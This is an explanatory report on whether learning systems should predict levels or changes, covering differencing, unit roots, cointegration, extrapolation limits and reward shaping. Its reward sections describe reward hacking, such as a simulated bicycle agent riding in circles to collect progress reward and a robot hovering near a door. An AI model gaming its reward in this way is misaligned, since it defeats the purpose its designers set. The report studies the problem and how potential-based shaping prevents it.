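# Predicting Changes or Levels: How the Choice of Target Variable Shapes What a System Learns

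## Levels, changes and the quantity a model is trained to output

Many learning systems deal with a quantity that changes over time, such as a share price, the position of a robot's arm or the score in a game. The designers of such a system must decide whether it should learn to produce the quantity's level, which is its value at a given moment, or its change, which is the difference between two successive levels. Statisticians also call this change an increment or a first difference. Designers face the same choice when a system learns from rewards, because they can reward it for how high a score is or for how much the score has just risen. In both settings, the chosen quantity is the target variable.

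Adding a change to the last known level gives the new level, so the choice between predicting changes and predicting levels is sometimes a matter of taste. But it can also affect how a system behaves in unfamiliar conditions, whether its errors grow, and how easily it earns reward for the wrong thing. A simple example with a price of 100 shows why.

### From levels to changes and back

Take a share that closes at 100, 103, 101 and 104 on four successive days.

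| Day | Level | Change | Return | Log return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | | |
| 2 | 103 | +3 | +3.00% | +0.02956 |
| 3 | 101 | −2 | −1.94% | −0.01961 |
| 4 | 104 | +3 | +2.97% | +0.02927 |

Differencing means replacing the column of levels with the column of changes. OTexts' textbook chapter *ARIMA models* points out that the new column is one entry shorter, because the first level has no predecessor to subtract. Adding the changes back onto the first level rebuilds the series, so the last level is 100 + 3 − 2 + 3 = 104. Forecasters call this integration. It needs the starting level because a share that closes at 500, 503, 501 and 504 has the same changes as one that closes at 100, 103, 101 and 104.

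A return is a relative change. Pappadà, in *Returns*, a set of university lecture slides, defines it as the change in price divided by the earlier price, so a move from 100 to 103 is a return of 3 percent. Returns compound rather than add up, so a gain of 10 percent followed by a loss of 10 percent takes a price from 100 to 110 and then to 99. The log return is the natural logarithm of the new price divided by the old one, and log returns do add up. The three in the table sum to 0.03922, the logarithm of 1.04, which is the log return for the whole rise from 100 to 104. For small movements, the return and the log return are almost equal.

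### One forecast in two forms

Suppose the last price is 100 and a model has to forecast tomorrow's. It can output "103" or "plus 3 percent", which are the same forecast. If the price turns out to be 105, the level forecast misses by 2, and its squared error (the usual penalty in training) is 4. The return forecast converts to 103, so its squared error is also 4. The errors match for every outcome because the forecast level is the last level plus the predicted change, so the last level cancels when one subtracts the forecast from the outcome.

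*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019), a paper on robot learning, notes that a model can represent the same set of functions whether it outputs levels or changes. With unlimited data and perfect training, a level forecaster and a change forecaster would therefore make identical forecasts.

Real training stops well short of that, and people sometimes act on forecasts. The target can still matter through the model's default output, the weighting of its errors, the way those errors add up in a long forecast, and the effect of its outputs on the world or on its own reward.

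### What a model outputs before it has learned anything

When a model trained to predict the change in price outputs zero, it is forecasting that tomorrow's price will equal today's, which forecasters call the naive or no-change forecast. A model trained to predict the level would be forecasting a price of zero with the same output. Training soon moves the level model off zero, but the easiest thing for it to learn is the average price in its data, and if it has learned only this, it will forecast the average whatever today's price is.

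Suppose the training prices ranged from 80 to 120, with an average of 100, and the price is now 150. The level model's default forecast is 100, a fall of a third overnight, while the change model's default is 150.

A Gaussian process interpolates between its training examples and returns to a preset value far away from them. In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) train one on differences, so that outside the data the predicted level stays constant instead of dropping to zero. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) write that machine learning models that forecast a series from its own past values have little capacity to predict beyond the range of their training data if they work on raw levels. They note that any method can use differencing the data beforehand as a remedy.

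Whether no change is the better default depends on the series. It is the best possible forecast for a random walk, in which each level equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step with an average of zero. For a series that jumps about a fixed average, like repeated throws of a pair of dice, the average is a better forecast than the last value. *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* (2014) contrasts these two strategies and, confusingly, calls the average "naive". A change model that has learned only the average of its own targets forecasts that average change, which OTexts calls drift, rather than no change. If prices rose by an average of 0.5 a day in training, the model's forecasts rise by 0.5 a day indefinitely, even if the rise has ended.

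Even when a model is trained to output changes, an unfamiliar level can still produce a strange output if the current level is among the inputs. The model in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* avoids this by leaving the robot's global position out of the inputs. It can still predict how far the robot will move, because a step forward covers about the same distance anywhere on the floor.

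### Scaling and weighting the errors

Changes are usually small compared with levels. Suppose a price has a standard deviation of 25 over the training period, while its daily changes have a standard deviation of 1. A model that predicts the level by copying yesterday's price accounts for 99.8 percent of the variance. Anything there is to learn about the market is in the remaining 0.2 percent, and a neural network has to reproduce its input very precisely before its output can reflect that part.

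In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) predict changes because, when two successive states of a robot are nearly alike, the robot's action seems to have almost no effect on the output. This problem gets worse as the time between states shrinks. A model trained to predict the change doesn't have to learn to copy the current state. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) adds that the narrower range of output values makes training more stable.

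The choice of target also affects how much each error counts in training. A robot's state mixes quantities in different units, and *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) warns that a model minimising raw squared error will overfit to whichever has the largest scale. Engineers therefore divide each quantity by its standard deviation, but levels and changes have different standard deviations. Suppose a robot's position has a standard deviation of 10 metres, and its change in position per step has one of 0.1 metres. For a joint angle, the corresponding figures are 1 radian and 0.5 radians. If the model misses the position by 0.1 metres and the angle by 0.1 radians, scaling by the standard deviations of the levels makes the squared error in the angle count 100 times as much as the one in the position. Scaling by those of the changes instead makes the position error count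 25 times as much as the angle error.

The two forecasts in the example above earned the same score because both were scored in price units. Measured in returns, a miss of 2 is 2 percentage points on a share that costs 100 and 20 points on a share that costs 10. Training on the squared error of returns therefore gives the second miss a hundred times the weight of the first. Because the last price is known when the model makes its forecast, switching from prices to returns changes only how much each case counts.

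Dividing the error by the outcome instead, as the popular mean absolute percentage error does, is riskier because it can reward forecasts that are too low. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 50 or 150. A forecast of 100 has an average percentage error of 67 percent, while a forecast of 50 has an average of only 33 percent. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* examines families of measures that can reward forecasts that are too low or too high in this way.

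### Errors in a long forecast

Many uses need more than the next value. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* describes the standard method, which is to forecast one period ahead, treat that forecast as data when forecasting the next period, and repeat for as many periods as desired. This is called a rollout, or recursive forecasting. The alternative is to forecast all steps at once, so that a single model outputs, say, the next 24 hourly values from real data alone.

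*Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of each method. A rollout needs only one simple one-step model, but its errors accumulate because each step builds on the errors of the step before. Forecasting all steps at once avoids this and captures how the steps depend on one another, but an ordinary model of this kind has no output beyond the last step it was trained on. Training a separate model for each step also avoids accumulation, but it uses the data less efficiently.

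How far ahead to forecast in one step is a separate decision from the choice of target, but the two interact. When a change model forecasts over many steps, it adds each predicted change to the previous predicted level. If every predicted change is 0.1 too high, the fiftieth level is 5 too high. The error grows more slowly if the model reacts to the rising level by predicting smaller changes. A level model whose forecasts lean towards the average reduces the accumulated error at every step, but it also shrinks genuine movements.

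"Predicting changes" can mean two things for a model that outputs all steps at once. In a 24-hour forecast, the model might output 24 hour-to-hour changes. The final level is then the last known level plus the sum of all 24 changes, so their errors still accumulate. Or the model might output each hour's difference from the last known level, so that recovering any hour's level takes one addition.

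### When outputs move the outcome or earn a reward

Prices, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts, because people who expect a higher price buy more, which pushes the price up. Economists call this expectation feedback. It is positive in this case and negative when higher forecasts lower the outcome, as when farmers who expect a high wheat price all plant more wheat.

With positive feedback, forecasters' habits can determine how the market behaves. Suppose tomorrow's price equals the average forecast, and the price has just moved from 100 to 103. If everyone forecasts no change, it stays at 103. If everyone extrapolates the trend, it goes to 106, 109 and 112. If everyone forecasts that it will fall back to its old average, it is at 100 tomorrow. All of these forecasts come exactly true, so their accuracy can't be used to judge which habit is better for the market. It therefore matters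 a good deal whether forecasters follow different habits when asked for a return instead of a price.

In reinforcement learning, as described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on its state, a description of its situation, using a rule called its policy. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how good that action was in that state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A discount factor between 0 and 1 usually multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as 0.35. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) introduce discounting for tasks that never end, where the undiscounted sum could grow without limit. The slides, like most of the field, call the sum of rewards the "return", but this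 report calls it the "total reward" to avoid confusion with the financial term.

Now let an agent's score start at 0 and go to 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3. An agent that earns the level at every step collects 12. An agent that earns the change collects 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3, and without discounting its total is always the final score minus the starting score, whatever happened in between. Being paid the level makes it worthwhile to climb early and stay up. Being paid the change makes staying up worth nothing. These are two different objectives, and even a flawless learner would behave differently under them, which was not true of the two forecasts. (One exact way of adding a payment for change to an existing reward, potential-based shaping, does leave the best policy as it was.)

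A system can exploit both rewards for levels and rewards for changes. Suppose a robot receives a reward at each step for being close to a door, and the task ends when it goes through. It may get more reward by staying just short of the door until time runs out. If it instead receives a reward for every step towards the door and no penalty for steps away, it can keep collecting reward by walking back and forth. Penalising the steps away prevents this. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system obtains high reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose.

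### Stability, extrapolation and exploitability

The two targets can differ in three properties: stability, extrapolation and exploitability. A system is stable if a small error or disturbance fades or stays small when the system's outputs feed back into it, through a rollout or a market, and unstable if the disturbance grows. Extrapolation is how well a system performs at levels outside the range of its training data. (Trend extrapolation is a particular forecasting rule, and can happen well inside that range.) Exploitability is how easily an agent can raise its reward without doing what the reward was for. A target can do well on one property and badly on another. For example, a change model may perform well at a price outside its training range but still drift away from the true values over a long rollout.

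The evidence on these properties includes theorems and experiments with people. A theorem holds whenever its assumptions do, so applying one to a real system requires checking that the system meets them. For instance, intermediate scores cancel exactly only when there is no discounting. Experiments can establish cause, because if participants are randomly assigned to forecast either prices or returns, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the question they were asked. However, professional traders with their own money at stake may not respond as volunteers do in a laboratory.

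Benchmarks score many methods on many data sets, but they isolate the effect of the target only if the model, data and scaling stay the same. They also need the no-change forecast as a baseline. Hewamalage and colleagues stress that any method that appears to beat this forecast on a random walk has done so by luck. A single training run in which an agent hacks its reward proves that the exploit exists, but a run without hacking proves much less, since the agent might have found the exploit with longer training or a different random starting point.

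## Forecasting theory: what differencing gains and what it loses

Economists and statisticians have studied differencing for decades because many of the series they forecast, such as national income and share prices, wander for years without returning to a fixed level. Differencing prevents some forecast errors and causes others. Which errors matter more depends on how the series behaves, how much data there is and how far ahead the forecast reaches.

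### Stationary series, random walks and unit roots

A series is stationary if its average, its spread and the correlation between its neighbouring values stay the same over time. Repeated throws of a die form a stationary series. A random walk isn't stationary, because its spread keeps growing. If each step has a variance of 1, the level has a variance of 100 after 100 steps.

One formula covers both cases:

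x(t) = φ x(t−1) + e(t)

Here e(t) is white noise, a sequence of uncorrelated shocks with an average of zero and a constant variance, and φ is the fraction of the previous level that carries over. When φ is 0, the series is white noise. When φ is 0.9, a shock of 10 adds 9 to the level one step later and 8.1 the step after that, and half of it is gone after about seven steps. When φ is 1, the series is a random walk and the whole shock stays in the level permanently. Economists often call φ the root of the series, so a random walk has a unit root.

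Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, note that a stationary series keeps crossing its average, with a finite expected time between crossings. For a series with a unit root, that expected time is infinite. The two can still be hard to tell apart in a short sample. With φ at 0.99, a shock takes 69 steps to lose half its effect, so 50 observations look much like 50 from a random walk.

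Differencing removes a unit root. When φ is 1, subtracting x(t−1) from both sides of the formula leaves only e(t) on the right, so the changes in a random walk are white noise.

### False relations between wandering levels

A regression fits a line that predicts one series from another. Its t-statistic, the estimated slope divided by its standard error, indicates whether the relation could be due to chance. With ordinary data, unrelated series produce a t-statistic larger than about 2 in one case in twenty.

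Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, tried this test on 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long. They found a significant relation in about three-quarters of the pairs. The average size of the t-statistic was 4.5, compared with the 0.8 expected in theory for unrelated series. They calculated that the threshold for significance should have been about 11 instead of 2. When they used five unrelated random walks to predict a sixth, 96 percent of the regressions passed the test. When they regressed changes on changes, between 2 and 10 percent passed, close to the intended 5 percent.

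The test fails because it treats the 50 observations as independent. Each value of a random walk is close to the one before, so the series is effectively a few long swings, and the swings of two unrelated series often line up by chance. A longer sample doesn't help. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, traces the problem to the statistician Udny Yule, whose 1926 simulations suggested that the correlation between some independent wandering series does not converge as the series get longer.

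Granger and Newbold also give an example with real data. A regression of British consumption on the money stock and one category of spending from 1947 to 1962 explained 99 percent of the variance in levels. The same regression in changes explained none of the variance in changes. Any learning system given many wandering levels as inputs runs the same risk, because it can fit the past closely using relations that don't help predict the future.

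### Why Box and Jenkins differenced first

In 1970 the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published a forecasting method that became standard. As Granger and Newbold summarise it, the forecaster differences the series until it is stationary, then models the result using its past values and past shocks. This is the ARIMA model, in which the "I" stands for "integrated". Economic series usually need differencing only once.

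A forecaster has only one history of each series to learn from. If the series is stationary, every part of that history is a sample of the same behaviour, so averaging over it gives useful estimates. But a random walk is not stationary, and its average past level does not help predict its next value. Granger and Newbold add that each new observation of a smooth series provides very little information because it is so close to the last one, whereas each new change is almost entirely new information. Estimates from changes are therefore more precise.

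Even so, they didn't recommend differencing everything. They suggested building models in both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

### How errors in predicted changes add up

Because a change model builds a long forecast by adding up predicted changes, its error in the level is the sum of its errors in the changes:

level error at step h = e(1) + e(2) + … + e(h)

If these errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², their variances add, so the level error after h steps has variance hσ² and standard deviation σ√h. The typical error grows only with the square root of the horizon because positive and negative errors partly cancel. If σ is 1, the typical error is 10 after 100 steps and 20 after 400.

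A constant bias never cancels, so the total error it causes grows in proportion to the horizon. If the bias is a tenth as large as the random error in each step, its total equals the accumulated random error at step 100 and exceeds it after that. In general, a bias of b per step reaches this point at step (σ/b)², where σ is the standard deviation of the random error in each step.

Errors may also be correlated without being biased. If each error carries over half of the previous one, the variance of the sum is eventually three times as large as it would be for independent errors of the same size, but it still grows in proportion to the horizon h. Yang (2026), in *Leaky-Integrator Reconstruction*, checked this by simulation. With independent errors, the typical level error grew as the horizon to the power 0.50. With correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 from one error to the next, the exponent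 stayed between 0.47 and 0.53. The errors of trained neural forecasters can add up faster because they are often also biased, and learned simulators can drift in long rollouts for the same reason.

Yang's remedy is to multiply the running total of predicted changes by a factor such as 0.9 before adding each new one. With a factor of 0.9 and independent errors, the typical accumulated error stays below 2.3 times the error of a single step. But this also shrinks real trends. If a series rises by 1 at every step, it is up by 100 after 100 steps, while the forecast levels off at a rise of 10.

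Some of the growth in error is unavoidable. *GatedLinear* (Tan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers a random walk with constant drift. The best possible forecast h steps ahead is the last level plus h times the drift, but its error variance is still hσ² because the individual steps are unpredictable. Differencing loses accuracy only when the level contained some information about the series' future direction.

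Long forecasts also make models harder to compare. One step ahead, the error in the level equals the error in the change, but over several steps the two can differ. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, warn that the ranking of two models can depend on whether the forecaster scores levels or changes. For example, if model A's level forecasts are 1 too high on each of the next two days, and model B's are 0.8 too high on the first day and 0.8 too low on the second, B has the smaller errors in levels. In changes, A's errors are 1 and 0 and B's are 0.8 and −1.6, so A is more accurate overall.

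### Differencing a series that did not need it

Differencing a series that is already stationary is called over-differencing, and it can increase the variance. For example, if w(t) is white noise with variance σ², then w(t) and w(t−1) are uncorrelated, so the change w(t) − w(t−1) has variance 2σ².

Differencing uncorrelated values also makes consecutive changes correlated. Today's value enters today's change with a plus sign and tomorrow's with a minus sign, so the covariance of the two changes is −σ². Dividing by their variance of 2σ² gives a correlation of −0.5. Changes further apart share no value and are uncorrelated.

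If a die has just come up 6, the next change will be −2.5 on average, because the average throw is 3.5. A model given the level can learn this directly and reach an error variance of σ², the variance of a single throw. A model given only past changes has an error variance of 2σ² if it forecasts no change, 1.5σ² if it uses the last change, and 1.09σ² if it uses the last ten. Ten changes show how far the latest throw is from the average of the last eleven, and that average is an estimate of the die's true average. The model can therefore recover most of what differencing removed, but it needs many past changes to do so.

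Granger and Newbold tested a milder case, in which each series was a random walk with white noise added. Regressions between the levels of unrelated series found false relations in 64 to 90 percent of runs. Regressions between their changes did so in 7 to 13 percent, about twice the intended rate. Differencing removed most of the false relations, but it also left neighbouring changes negatively correlated, which distorted the test slightly.

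### A series that slowly returns to its mean

Many real series lie between white noise and a random walk. A simple model of such a series is x(t) = 0.9x(t−1) + e(t), where the series has a mean of zero and the noise e(t) has a variance of 1. The variance V of the series doesn't change over time, so V = 0.81V + 1, which gives V = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26.

A level model with the correct formula multiplies the current level by 0.9 for each step ahead. At long horizons its forecast is close to zero, so its error is nearly equal to the series' deviation from its mean, which has a variance of 5.26. The no-change forecast stays at the current level, so its error is the difference between the current and future levels. At long horizons these are almost independent and each has a variance of 5.26, so the error has a variance of about 10.53.

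| Steps ahead | Error variance, level forecast | Error variance, no-change forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.43 | 4.31 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 4.62 | 6.86 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 5.19 | 9.25 | 1.78 |
| 50 | 5.26 | 10.47 | 1.99 |
| Limit | 5.26 | 10.53 | 2.00 |

One step ahead, the no-change forecast is only 5 percent worse, so a short test would barely reveal the difference. The square-root law doesn't hold here, because the changes aren't independent. When the series is far above its mean, falls are more likely than rises, which keeps the error from growing without limit.

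The loss comes from ignoring the current level, and a model can avoid it while still predicting changes. Subtracting x(t−1) from both sides of the formula gives:

x(t) − x(t−1) = −0.1x(t−1) + e(t)

A change model that takes the current level as an input can learn the coefficient of −0.1. Its forecasts then match the level model's at every horizon.

The ranking reverses if the series is a random walk. Suppose its steps have a variance of 1 and it is now at 20. The level model estimated φ at 0.9 from an earlier period when the series averaged zero, so it forecasts a level of 18 for the next step and 7 for the tenth. The no-change forecast stays at 20, which is the best possible forecast. Ten steps ahead, the no-change forecast has a mean squared error of 10, and the level model has one of about 180. Of that, 170 comes from pulling the forecast 13 units towards a mean that the series has no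 tendency to return to.

### What a test for a unit root adds

The forecaster rarely knows φ and has to estimate it. The Dickey–Fuller test regresses the change on the previous level. The true coefficient is φ − 1, so it is 0 if the series has a unit root and −0.1 if φ is 0.9. The test assumes a unit root unless the estimated coefficient is far enough below zero, and it uses special thresholds because the usual ones are not valid for random walks.

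Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, compared always differencing, never differencing, and using a unit root test to choose between them. They simulated series that followed the formula above around a rising trend, with values chosen to resemble American national output. They tried roots from 0.5 to 1, samples of 25 to 1,000 observations and horizons of up to 100 steps, with 20,000 simulated series for each root and sample size.

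When the root was 1, differencing always gave better forecasts than modelling levels, and its advantage grew with the horizon. When the root was 0.5, modelling levels was always better. When the root was 0.9, differencing was better in small samples and modelling levels was better in large ones, where the error ratio approached 2 at long horizons, as in the table above.

When the true root was 0.99, differencing gave better forecasts until the sample exceeded about 600 observations, even though it wrongly assumes a root of 1. In larger samples, the level model was only slightly better. When the true root is close to 1, estimates from small samples tend to be too low, which pulls forecasts towards the trend too quickly. Occasionally the estimate is above 1 and the forecast explodes. Fixing the root at 1 introduces a small error but prevents both of these larger ones, so the true model doesn't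 always forecast best.

Using the test to decide whether to difference worked at least as well as always differencing for almost all sample sizes and horizons. Compared with never differencing, the test improved forecasts of quarterly data with 80 to 200 observations when the root was 0.97 or higher. At 0.9, a plain level model was better because the test often failed to detect that the series was stationary. Because estimated roots for quarterly economic series are usually above 0.97, Diebold and Kilian recommend testing for nearly all forecasts of trending economic data. They call their results tentative because every simulated series followed one simple formula. None of the series contained a sudden break.

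### Predicting a change from the gap between levels

When several series move together, differencing each one separately can discard useful information. According to *Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration*, Granger found the solution, cointegration, while trying to refute the economist David Hendry's criticism of the work on false regressions. Two series are cointegrated if each has a unit root but some weighted difference between them is stationary, which means that each can wander anywhere as long as the two don't wander far apart.

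Imagine that gold costs 103 in one city and 100 in another. Both prices follow something like a random walk, but traders buy where gold is cheap and sell where it is dear, so the gap tends to close. An error-correction model predicts each change from the current gap:

- change in the higher price = −0.2 × gap + noise
- change in the lower price = +0.1 × gap + noise

With a gap of 3, the model forecasts prices of 102.4 and 100.3 for the next day. The gap shrinks by 30 percent a day, and both forecasts approach 101. A model given only past changes cannot detect the gap. A model that pulls each price back to its own historical average repeats the mistake the level model made on the random walk. The error-correction model avoids both problems by predicting changes while keeping the levels among its inputs.

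Engle and Granger prove that a set of series is cointegrated if and only if it has an error-correction form, so a model in changes alone is misspecified for such series. A model in levels alone is valid but leaves out a constraint that could make its estimates more precise and its long-horizon forecasts better.

Engle and Granger estimate the error-correction model in two steps. First they regress one level on the other, which is the same kind of regression that produced so many false relations between random walks. Then they use the residual, or gap, to predict the changes. The gap is stationary only if the series are cointegrated, so they also test it to see whether the relation is real.

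Cointegration can be difficult to detect. In their simulations, the most powerful test detected it only 20 percent of the time when nine-tenths of the gap between the series carried over to the next period, and 66 percent of the time when eight-tenths did. In real data, they found consumption and income were cointegrated, as were short-term and long-term interest rates, but wages and prices were not.

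### After a sudden shift in level

An error-correction model, like any model that pulls its forecasts towards a mean, depends on the relation it has learned. Clements and Hendry argue that most systematic forecast failures in economics happen when such a mean suddenly moves, a change they call a location shift.

Suppose a series closes half the distance to its mean at each step. The mean has been 100 for a long time and then jumps to 110. Without noise, the series rises to 105, 107.5, 108.75 and so on. The table compares three one-step-ahead forecasts, each made with the latest data. The differenced model applies the level model's formula to changes, so it forecasts each change to be half the previous one.

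| Steps after the shift | Actual level | Level model | No change | Differenced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 2 | 107.50 | 102.50 | 105.00 | 107.50 |
| 3 | 108.75 | 103.75 | 107.50 | 108.75 |
| 4 | 109.38 | 104.38 | 108.75 | 109.38 |

The level model's forecasts are all 5 too low until someone re-estimates its mean. It also gets the direction wrong. When the series is at 105, the model forecasts a fall to 102.5, but the series rises to 107.5. Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, notes that after a shift, forecasts from this kind of model tend to move in the opposite direction to the data.

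The error of the no-change forecast halves at each step, and the differenced model is exactly right from the second step on. Neither contains the old mean. Clements and Hendry explain that the latest observed change reflects all its causes, including those the forecaster doesn't know about. But differencing doesn't help to foresee the shift, and all three forecasts miss it by the same amount. Clements and Hendry concede that a purely differenced forecast tracks events after they happen more than it predicts them.

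This faster recovery makes the forecasts noisier when there is no shift. If the noise has a variance of 1, the one-step error variance is then 1 for the level model, 1.33 for the no-change forecast and 2 for the differenced model. The differenced model's error variance is double the level model's because its error includes both the last shock, which the forecast carries forward, and the next one.

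After the jump of 10, the level model's mean squared error is 26, so differencing is well worth the extra noise. If the mean had moved by only 1, the level model's error would have been 1.25, still lower than either alternative's. Differencing therefore reduces overall error when shifts are large compared with the noise and happen often enough.

### Levels outside the training range

A shift can also take a series to levels outside the range of a model's training data, and some models can't forecast such levels. A regression tree, for example, sorts cases into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the last price was above 115, and forecasts the average of the training targets in the group. An average can't be higher than the highest value that went into it, so a tree trained on prices from 80 to 120 can't forecast more than 120, even when today's price is 150. It puts 150 in the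 same group as 119 and may forecast 118.

A random forest, which averages the forecasts of many trees, has the same limit. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it, so its output can go slightly past the training range. But its forecast is still constant beyond the last threshold in any tree, so it is the same for a price of 150 as for one of 200.

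If the target is the change, the tree can forecast prices at the new level. Suppose that in the training data, the average change after two rises in a row was +0.4. If the price rises twice in a row to 150, the tree outputs 0.4 and the forecast is 150.4. As with other change models, this works best if the price is not among the inputs, because a tree that sorts cases by price will treat 150 like 120.

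Linear models can output any level, but they often make a milder error. Tan and colleagues consider a model whose forecast is a weighted sum of past levels. If all the levels rise by 50, the forecast rises by 50 times the sum of the weights. If the weights sum to 0.95, it rises by 47.5 and ends up 2.5 too low. Only weights that sum to exactly 1 avoid this error, and Tan and colleagues think ordinary training is very unlikely to find them, especially if it penalizes large weights. A model that predicts the next change from past changes and adds it to the last level includes the whole rise automatically.

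Even when a tree is trained on changes, later changes can still fall outside the range in its training data. A share that moves by up to 3 a day at a price of 100 may move by up to 30 a day at a price of 1,000, and a tree trained on changes at the lower price can't forecast a move of more than 3. If the target is the return, a daily move of 3 percent is within the training range at either price, so the tree can forecast a rise of 30 at 1,000.

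## Reward theory: when paying for progress leaves the best behaviour unchanged

A forecaster who switches from levels to changes is still trying to get the same number right, but a designer who makes that switch in a reward may unintentionally give the agent a new objective. Two researchers in Copenhagen discovered this with a simulated bicycle.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to ride a bicycle to a distant goal. The agent had to learn to balance and to steer towards the goal at the same time. Randløv (1998) describes the balancing task alone in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). The agent could turn the handlebars and shift its weight, and its only feedback was a penalty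 for falling over. It fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

An agent that rides at random hardly ever reaches a distant goal, so a reward for arriving gives it almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add rewards that guide the agent along the way, a method called reward shaping. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

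Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides its bicycle in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, half of each lap brings it 60 metres closer and the other half takes it 60 metres back, so it earns 60 points per lap. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points and then nothing more. Without discounting, riding in circles has earned more after 17 laps.

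Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states with the goal at one end. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Going back and forth then earns 1 per round trip, and an agent that does it for long enough collects more than 100. If the designer also takes away 3 for every step back, a round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonuses.

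Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same failure in football. A designer rewards a robot for scoring goals and adds a reward for getting the ball, but the accumulated reward for touching the ball outweighs the reward for scoring. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999) describes a team of simulated players that David Andre and Astro Teller evolved for the simulator league of the 1998 RoboCup, a robot football tournament. People often tell the ball-touching story about this team, but the paper doesn't report a player that kept touching the ball, and the scoring system it describes would have made the habit pointless.

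Andre and Teller gave their programs partial credit for getting near the ball, kicking it and keeping it in the opponents' half, because the programs started out too weak to score goals. They scaled these credits so that each one outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Nearness counted for at most a thousandth of a point and kicking for at most a hundredth, while a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. In a longer version of the paper, they explain that once a player had reached the kicking limit by kicking the ball repeatedly, more kicks earned nothing.

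### One task under five rewards

A task with three states shows why the exact form of a progress reward matters. The agent starts at S and can move to N, which is near the goal G. At N it can wait, go back to S, or move to G, where it receives a reward of 4 and the task ends. The designer sets the potential to 1 at N and 0 at S and G. The discount factor is 0.9.

With no added reward, finishing is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, because the reward of 4 arrives on the second step. Any policy that never finishes is worth 0.

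Suppose the agent also earns the level, meaning the potential of each state it enters. Finishing is now worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. Staying at N is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the best policy is to stop just short of the goal.

Now suppose the agent receives a reward for gains in potential and no penalty for losses. Hovering is worth 1, because it produces only one gain. Moving back and forth between S and N earns 1 on every other step, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. That is more than the 4.6 for finishing, so the agent does better by repeating the loop, as in the bicycle example.

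The designer could raise the reward at the goal. A reward of 5 would make finishing worth 5.5, more than cycling. But the reward needed depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, cycling is worth about 50, so the goal would have to be worth almost 50 too.

With potential-based shaping, the agent earns 0.9 times the new potential, minus the old potential. Moving from S to N earns 0.9. Moving from N to G earns 4 + 0 − 1 = 3, or 2.7 after discounting, so finishing is worth 3.6. An agent that hovers at N earns 0.9 for getting there and then loses 0.1 at every step. Those losses add up to 0.9 after discounting, so hovering is worth 0.

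| Added reward | Finish | Hover at N | Cycle between S and N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Level | 4.60 | 10 | 5.26 |
| Gains only | 4.60 | 1 | 5.26 |
| Plain change (new − old) | 3.70 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Potential-based shaping | 3.60 | 0 | 0 |

### The theorem and its proof

The last row of the table matches the first, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this always happens when the start has a potential of 0. Write g for the discount factor and Φ for the potential. The shaping reward for a step is:

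F = g × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

The theorem is that adding F to any reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. This holds for any potential the designer chooses, even a bad one.

To prove it, let the agent pass through states with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is:

(gΦ₁ − Φ₀) + g(gΦ₂ − Φ₁) + g²(gΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

The first bracket contains +gΦ₁, which is cancelled by the −gΦ₁ in the second. The second also contains +g²Φ₂, which the third cancels. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ₀. (After n steps, a term gⁿΦₙ also remains, but it shrinks to zero as n grows if g is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits.) The total reward on any path is therefore the original total minus Φ₀. Since Φ₀ depends only on where the agent started, every policy loses the same amount and their order stays the same. This also holds when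 outcomes are random, because the terms cancel on every possible path and therefore on average.

Klassen presents another proof, which uses the value of each action instead of whole paths. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a given state by that state's potential, so the best action remains the best. It lowers the value of every policy from that state by the same amount, so a policy that falls 0.5 short of the best total in the shaped task also falls 0.5 short in the original. This matters because training rarely finds a perfect policy.

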